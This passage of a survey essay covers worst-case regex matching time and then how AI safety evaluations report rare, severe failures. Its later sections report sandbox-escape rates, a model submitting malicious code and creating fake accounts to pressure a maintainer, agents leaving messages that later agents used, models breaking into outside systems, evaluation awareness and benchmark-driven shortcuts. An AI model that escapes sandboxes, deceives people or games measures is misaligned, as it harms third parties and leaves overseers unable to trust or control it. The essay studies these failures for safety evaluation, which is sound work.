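Java's position has changed little since the survey. Buchholz (2021), in *JEP draft*, proposed giving Java predictable regex performance, but the proposal was still a draft when its page was last updated in May 2025. Java developers who want a linear-time guarantee still need a separate library. A quadratic example that Peters posted in early 2026 suggests that Python's engine also lacks a general defence.

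Linear-time engines have gained some features. *RE#* (Varatalu, Veanes and Ernits, 2024) presented an engine that supports a restricted form of look-around and can require a match to fit two patterns at once, or to not fit a pattern. Backreferences are still a problem. Liu, Çakar and colleagues (2026) showed that backreferences can cause quadratic or worse matching time in patterns that existing detectors report as safe. They also found 45 previously unknown cases of quadratic or worse matching time in the rules of Snort, a program that detects network intrusions.

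### Finding every match can still take quadratic time

A linear-time engine guarantees linear time only for a single search. Many programs need every match, for example to replace a word throughout a document. They usually find the first match, start a new search where it ended, and repeat. A text of n characters can require about n searches, and each may read the rest of the text, so the total can reach O(m × n²).

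*the quadratic problem nobody fixed* (2026), a post by RE#'s developer Ian Erik Varatalu, shows this with the pattern `.*a|b`. The pattern matches either any run of characters that ends in an a, or a single b. On the text bbbb, the engine does the following:

1. Starting at the first letter, it reads all four letters looking for an a. There is none, so it reports the first b as a match.
2. Starting at the second letter, it reads the remaining three, finds no a and reports the second b.
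3. It reads two letters from the third position and reports the third b.
4. It reads the last letter and reports it.

That makes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 steps. For n letters, the total is n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2. That is about half a million steps for 1,000 letters and 500 billion for a million. The engine needs to read only one letter to establish that the `b` matches, but it can't report the match yet because a later `a` would produce a longer match, which would take priority.

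The full stop normally doesn't match a line break, so this pattern is harmless in text with short lines but slow on files with very long lines, such as compressed JavaScript or some data files. Many patterns, such as `[A-Z][a-z]+`, don't have this problem. That pattern matches a capital letter followed by lower-case ones, so each match ends at the first character that isn't a lower-case letter, and the engine never has to read far ahead.

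docs.rs warns about the quadratic bound and states that there is no way to avoid it without changing which matches the engine returns. One such change is to stop at the earliest possible match, as Intel's engine Hyperscan does. Rust's lower-level regex-automata library has an option for this too. The total time is then linear, but `a+` finds four matches in aaaa instead of one. A program that replaces each match with a dash would therefore write four dashes where the user expected one.

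RE# keeps the longer matches. It reads the text backwards to mark every position where a match could start, then forwards to find where the longest match from each starting position ends. In normal mode, the forward pass handles one match at a time and can still take quadratic time. A "hardened" mode follows all the candidates together. Varatalu timed both on a deliberately difficult case:

| Input size | Normal mode (ms) | Hardened mode (ms) |
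|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.028 |
| 5,000 | 18 | 0.146 |
| 10,000 | 73 | 0.303 |
| 50,000 | 1,800 | 1.6 |

From 10,000 to 50,000, the time in normal mode grows about 25-fold and the time in hardened mode about fivefold, as expected for quadratic and linear growth. On ordinary text, however, hardened mode was 3 to 8.7 times slower for the five patterns Varatalu tested. Hardened mode also rejects look-around, and neither mode can report what each group in the pattern matched.

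Varatalu left hardened mode off by default, mainly because it slows down every search to prevent a rare problem. Varatalu was also concerned about benchmark comparisons, writing "i can't afford losses here". But Varatalu acknowledged that assuming users probably won't hit the slow case is the kind of reasoning that leads to outages. Pressure to win on average speed can therefore influence default settings even when the developer understands the worst case and has already written protection against it.

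In the discussion *finding all regex matches has always been O(n²)*, RE#'s developer explained that other engines can't simply copy its method because it returns slightly different matches. When the pattern `a|ab` is applied to the text `ab`, RE# returns the longest match, `ab`, while most engines return `a` because it comes first in the pattern.

In November 2026, Uezato proved that finding all non-overlapping matches can take linear time under POSIX rules, which also prefer the longest match. The method reports what each group matched, too. It reads the text backwards once and records, for every starting position, where the preferred match would end. It then moves through the starting positions from left to right, skipping past each match it reports. On a run of b's, the backward pass records a one-letter match at every position, so the forward pass doesn't need to search.

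The total time is O(m(n + 1)), practically the same as for one search. The proof doesn't cover backreferences or counted repetitions such as `a{5}`. The method also needs the whole text before it can report the first match, so it is unsuitable for a continuous stream of data.

### SafeRE, a linear-time engine written by agents

*SafeRE* (Aftandilian, June 2026) describes a linear-time regex library for Java. Coding agents wrote all the code. Aftandilian had worked on Google's Java team, which once considered building such a library but could not justify the estimated two engineer-years of work. With agents, Aftandilian could build it as a spare-time project, dividing up the tasks, reviewing code and stepping in when the agents went in the wrong direction.

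The project started as a Java version of RE2, so the agents had a bounded algorithm to work from. The harder part was making SafeRE a drop-in replacement for `java.util.regex`, Java's standard engine, which has been in use since 2002. For example, RE2 and Java both accept the expression `[[:lower:]]` but interpret it differently. SafeRE inherited RE2's interpretation, so it could return a wrong answer without an error message.

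Aftandilian relied mainly on testing to find such differences, and expanded it in stages:

1. The agents worked through the existing test suites of RE2 and RE2/J until no tests failed.
2. Aftandilian substituted SafeRE for Java's engine in six large open-source projects, ran their tests and fixed the bugs that came up.
3. A fuzzer generated further cases and found more bugs.
4. Exhaustive sweeps produced every regex of certain forms and compared SafeRE's results with those of Java's engine. They cover about 20 billion cases and take days to run.

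The sweeps found bugs that ordinary tests would have missed, but even 20 billion cases cover only fairly simple patterns. A set of ten characters can form 10 billion ten-character strings, even before counting the texts to match them against.

The comparisons also check answers, not running time. Java's engine has to finish before its answer can be compared, so the sweeps can't include inputs that make it hang. SafeRE's protection against those inputs depends on its algorithm and on whether the agents implemented it correctly. A mistake that made matching quadratic could leave every answer unchanged, as FrankenSQLite's slow scan did. Timing the library on inputs of increasing length would help detect such a mistake.

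Aftandilian doesn't yet claim that SafeRE is ready for production, and says the only way to know is for someone to deploy it. By the time of the post, a few users had tried it and reported problems. The post mentions performance tuning but gives no timings, and Aftandilian doesn't appear to have published performance results since.

SafeRE and FRE are both regex engines written by agents, but they differ in more than supervision. FRE's agent was trying to raise a speed score, while SafeRE's agents were trying to reproduce the behaviour of Java's regex engine within a fixed bound on running time. A shortcut that helped only on benchmark inputs would have raised FRE's score but would not have helped SafeRE match Java's answers. SafeRE also started from RE2's algorithm, whereas FRE fell back on naive algorithms for some complex patterns, at least in its compiled mode. These differences make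 it impossible to tell how much supervision contributed. It is also unclear which engine is better, because Luu measured FRE's speed on a holdout and nobody appears to have published a similar test of SafeRE.

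## Reporting rare extreme failures in safety evaluations

Some regex engines have a proven limit on their running time, but nobody has a comparable proof about what a language model will do, so developers and government institutes run safety tests. They often report a failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of trials. This is also an average, and it can be low even if one of the failures does great harm.

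### Frequency, severity and the number of uses

A failure rate counts every failure as equally bad. Suppose one coding agent fails on 1% of its tasks, and each failure costs a dollar to put right. Another fails on only 0.01%, but each failure destroys data worth a million dollars. The second agent has the better failure rate by a factor of 100. Over 10,000 tasks, though, the first would cost about $100 and the second about $1 million, because

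expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average harm per failure

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) also separates how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood. The possible damage depends on what an agent can reach, and the company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access Anthropic would have rejected a year earlier.

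Failures can become less frequent but more severe. *Overview* is an outside summary of the system card (the developer's document on a new model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. It reports that the rate of destructive actions fell from 25% to 0.8% over two model generations. It also reports the card's argument that the rare failures could have worse consequences because the model is more capable. If the average failure did about 31 times as much damage, it would cancel out the lower rate and leave the expected harm per use unchanged, and wider use would then raise the total harm.

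Expected harm is itself an average, so a million losses of one dollar count the same as one loss of a million dollars. That makes it a poor guide when the large loss is permanent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals with reversible and irreversible threats separately.

### What a test with no failures can rule out

Suppose a model gets through 1,000 independent trials without a failure. Its true failure rate may be zero, or it may just be low enough for 1,000 trials to miss. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

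(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

For 1,000 trials, the limit is about 0.3%. A model with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

| Trials, all without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

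The 95% describes how often the method works. If the true rate were above 0.3%, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one failure. The test can't rule out 3,000 failures, but that doesn't mean they are likely.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation.) A result like this is more reassuring when it comes from more trials. Even after 100 trials without sabotage, a model could still sabotage nearly 3% of such tasks.

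The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester runs ten scenarios 100 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, the 1,000 trials provide no more information than ten trials would. The upper limit on the share of dangerous scenarios is then 26% rather than 0.3%.

The last assumption is that the trials resemble real use, and there is direct evidence against it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations from actual use. The situations were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they suspect a test.

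Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results about equally clearly, in opposite directions. The gap therefore seems to depend on what a model thinks the test measures. For these models, a failure rate from testing would probably overstate the rate in use, but another set of tests could just as well understate it.

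Developers don't always publish enough for readers to judge how awareness of being tested affects failure rates. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model gave 43% of the audit transcripts a high score for this awareness. On a plain reading of the scale, a high score means that the awareness influenced something the tested model did. The card gives little indication of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the failure rates up or down.

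### Success on every try and success on at least one

Some benchmarks run each task several times to measure an agent's consistency. *τ-bench* (2024), which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k tries at a task, averaged over the tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that it succeeds on at least one of k tries. This suits work such as writing code against reliable tests, where a user can discard failed attempts. In customer service, a mishandled refund still affects the customer even if the agent's other attempts succeed.

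Two hypothetical agents can have the same expected score of 80% on ten tasks but fail in different ways. Agent A has an 80% chance of success on each task, while agent B always succeeds on eight and always fails the other two.

| | One try | All eight tries (pass^8) | At least one of eight (pass@8) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent A | 80% | 17% | over 99.99% |
| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Agent B is easier to manage because its user can learn which two tasks not to give it, whereas nobody can predict when agent A will fail.

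To estimate pass^k for one task, a tester runs it repeatedly, counts the successes, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any group of three must include a success.

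*Beyond pass@1* (2026) quotes an early result from *τ-bench* in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model far behind current ones, succeeded on 61% of single tries at retail tasks but succeeded on all eight tries only 25% of the time. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. It must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which the 61% average doesn't show.

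Newer models still show large gaps between solving a task once and solving it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, solving 93.89% of tasks at least once, but its pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, was only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.31%, and second on pass^20, with 46.89%, so the best choice of model depends on whether the user can tolerate a failed attempt.

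The method for estimating pass^k also affects the reported score. GPT-5.2 succeeded on all 20 tries in 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, but the published pass^20 is 11.75% because the paper raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 tries therefore counts as 0.36 of a success instead of zero, which is generous for a measure meant to expose rare failures.

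If a safety test counts a try as a success when the agent takes no harmful action, then 1 − pass^k is the probability of at least one harmful action in k tries. An agent that behaves safely 99.9% of the time has about a 10% chance of doing something harmful at least once in 100 independent tries, and a more than 99% chance in 5,000. But pass^k measures only how often an agent fails, not how harmful each failure is. It also requires repeated runs, which add a lot of computation, especially when tasks involve tools or several agents, according to the survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025).

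### The worst group and the worst change

A tester can also group the tasks and report the worst group's result. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis tasks, does this for three tiers of decisions, labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". On the "divert" tier, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts, and the best agent got 11% of the tasks right on all three. The failures recurred when agents repeated the same tasks, so averaging over more attempts would not have removed them.

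The other two tiers show why an agent's overall score can mislead. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on "stop" tasks and more reliable on "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. Going ahead when an agent should stop is often the worse mistake, so two agents with equal averages could pose very different risks.

Grouping tasks also helps when a new version of an agent replaces an old one. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves on every run, on some runs, and on none. It then compares the same tasks before and after a change using McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks that switched category. If an update makes 12 tasks reliable and 10 others unreliable, the overall score barely changes, even though 10 tasks that users depended on no longer succeed on every run.

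### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Testing three million times is usually too expensive. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information out of a small test in which nothing goes wrong. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one the next time. The researchers call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. It can differ between two queries even if every observed answer to both was harmless.

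Their forecast takes four steps:

1. Take 100 to 1,000 test queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the worst of 90,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

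The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Its effect is easiest to see with invented numbers:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

Each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros. A tester who ran 1,000 such queries once each would almost certainly see no harmful answer, but a set of 100,000 would probably include one that gets a harmful answer one time in ten.

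In the main experiment, the queries asked for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They made forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries and compared them with measurements on the same number of queries. When they used 900 test queries to make forecasts for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings.

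The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must typically have been wrong by a factor in the thousands. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and those errors are the dangerous ones because they make a model appear safer than it is. A simpler method that extrapolated from all the test queries, not just the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

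Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one harmful answer when each query runs once. This probability can be high even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If three million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the probability of at least one is 95%.

A second experiment used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model a role such as medical or sales assistant. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as seeking more power. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no prompt in the test had reached a probability of 0.5, which is when a developer would need a forecast. Answers to such questions may not match what a model does in an open-ended task.

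The method is also sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, because it fits a line through ten points. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a widely used model answers billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking this would cost too much. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach when something fails, so the worst real query may be of a kind that the test never sampled.

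*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related calculation to estimate the chance that at least one future query exceeds a chosen level of risk. If a share q of queries stays at or below that level, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is 1 − q^n. With q = 99.9%, this is about 26% for 300 queries and over 99% for 5,000. The test used 7,725 queries, 30% to make the forecast and the rest to stand in for deployment. All were paraphrases of 309 originals, so they were probably more alike than the queries a deployed model would receive.

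### A rate from Anthropic

In November 2026, Anthropic published results on its models' tendency to leave a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test for this behaviour. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness and puts something useful outside. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the test has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of flawed sandbox, and that Anthropic distinguishes between trying to get outside, using what is there, and using it without a good reason.

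| What counts as a failure | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reached or tried to reach outside | | | 21–32% |
| Used something from outside without a good reason | 25.8% | 12.7% | 0.6–1.6% |

Recent models reach outside in up to a third of cases or in about 1%, depending on how failure is defined. Both figures are correct, so a report could alarm or reassure readers by choosing which one to give. A failure rate is hard to interpret without the definition of failure behind it.

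The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is far too large to be chance, and only a rate measured on the same scenarios could have shown it. But if each model ran about 1,700 independent scenarios, a result near 1% has a margin of error of roughly 0.5 percentage points, so the test could not reliably distinguish a model that scored 0.8% from one that scored 1.2%.

When Anthropic combined several safeguards, five models had no cases of unjustified use. If the 1,700 scenarios are independent, the upper limit on the true rate is about 0.18%. If the outcome depends only on the kind of sandbox, there are effectively only 26 trials and the limit is about 11%. According to 杨, Anthropic warns against treating its rates as the probability of such behaviour in real use. The scenarios are deliberately tempting and the main tests ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so real rates could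 well be lower.

These rates also don't show what the models did in each scenario. Reading a harmless log file and taking an administrator's password could each count as one use of something from outside.

### An incident from the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) is about a single event. During a cybersecurity test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

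UK AISI had already published the counts in August. According to its *Incident Report*, seven models attempted the same kind of challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
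|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

A share of 8% over all 122 runs would not accurately describe any of these models. The zero in the last row is also weak evidence, because the five models averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

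The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions, and later agents found and used them. The institute counted 19 separate actions, but most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The same events could count as 19 failures, 10, or little more than one, depending on the unit used to count them.

The written account includes details that a failure rate can't convey. A human reviewer stopped the malicious code, and in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. The institute had also left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. For these reasons, UK AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It claims only that the behaviour "was possible, sustained, and new".

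The institute then ran simulated versions of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The five clean records in the original test were therefore a poor guide, at least to how models behave in general. Repeating a serious incident under controlled conditions is a practical way to estimate how often it happens.

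### The case against reporting only the worst

The worst result in a test depends partly on luck. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time on every kind of task, and a tester divides 1,000 trials into 20 groups of 50. There is about an 80% chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 6% or more. A reader would mistake that group for a weak spot. Running the worst group again with fresh trials would usually reveal the mistake.

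The worst failure found also depends on how thoroughly someone searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected the models to the internet. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

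Three cases in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 even though the company found another incident, because most of the added transcripts came from situations with little opportunity for this kind of failure. The most informative denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had real internet access but believed it had none. Without that number, reporting the count of four incidents is clearer than reporting either rate.

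Comparing developers by the incidents they report is unfair, because a company that reads 481 million transcripts will tend to have more incidents to report than one that reads 10,000, even if its models are safer. If customers and regulators judged companies by their worst published incident, the easiest way for a company to improve its standing would be to stop looking for incidents.

### The case against reporting only an average

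An average lets harmless cases outweigh a grave one. If a new model avoids 50 of its predecessor's trivial failures in 1,700 scenarios but adds one that would wipe a hospital's records, the failure rate falls by almost three percentage points. The tester's choice of scenarios determines how much each kind of failure counts toward the average, and adding easy scenarios lowers the failure rate without changing the model.

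Even a very low rate can mean many failures. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports one class of unwanted behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still be almost 100 cases per million. The card describes these cases as attempts to finish the user's task, with no sign of an independent goal. This description matters more than a more precise rate would.

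A description of an incident is also easier to act on than a failure rate. After the July test, UK AISI introduced tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. The institute could not have identified any of those changes from a failure rate of 8%. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat observed misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought the situation was simulated. Otherwise, testers could explain away nearly every bad result.

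### How evaluators report both

Several papers report an average alongside a stricter measure. *τ-bench* keeps the average success rate as its main score and adds pass^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* gives the single-try rate with a 95% confidence interval, both 20-try measures, and the number of tasks on which each model always or never succeeded. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats reliability as worth measuring in its own right, and describes *τ-bench* as valuable partly because its explicit rules on refunds and fees let a tester check whether an agent stays within its limits. These measures cover frequency and consistency, but a safety report would also have to cover severity.

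Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card comes closer to that. Beside its rate of under 0.01%, it describes an incident in which an outside tester saw the model exploit a sandbox weakness to read files, and it rates the incident as low in severity. Hsu and Arnesen plan another useful addition, tracking the gap between behaviour in tests and in use.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to report serious incidents to the authorities. It does not require a confidence limit, a worst-group result or the number of transcripts searched, so two companies can both comply and publish figures that cannot be compared.

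For the most extreme risks, there may be no failures to count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* addresses these risks with an argument made up of separate claims, for example that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that harm from known misalignment is low. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A reader can challenge one claim without rejecting the rest, which is hard to do with a single score.

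The final rating still rests on judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is "low", but describes the company's decisions about small increases in risk as "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz also asks what higher result on the biology tests would have crossed the company's threshold. If a developer stated its threshold in advance, for the worst case as well as the average, a bad result would be much harder to explain away later.
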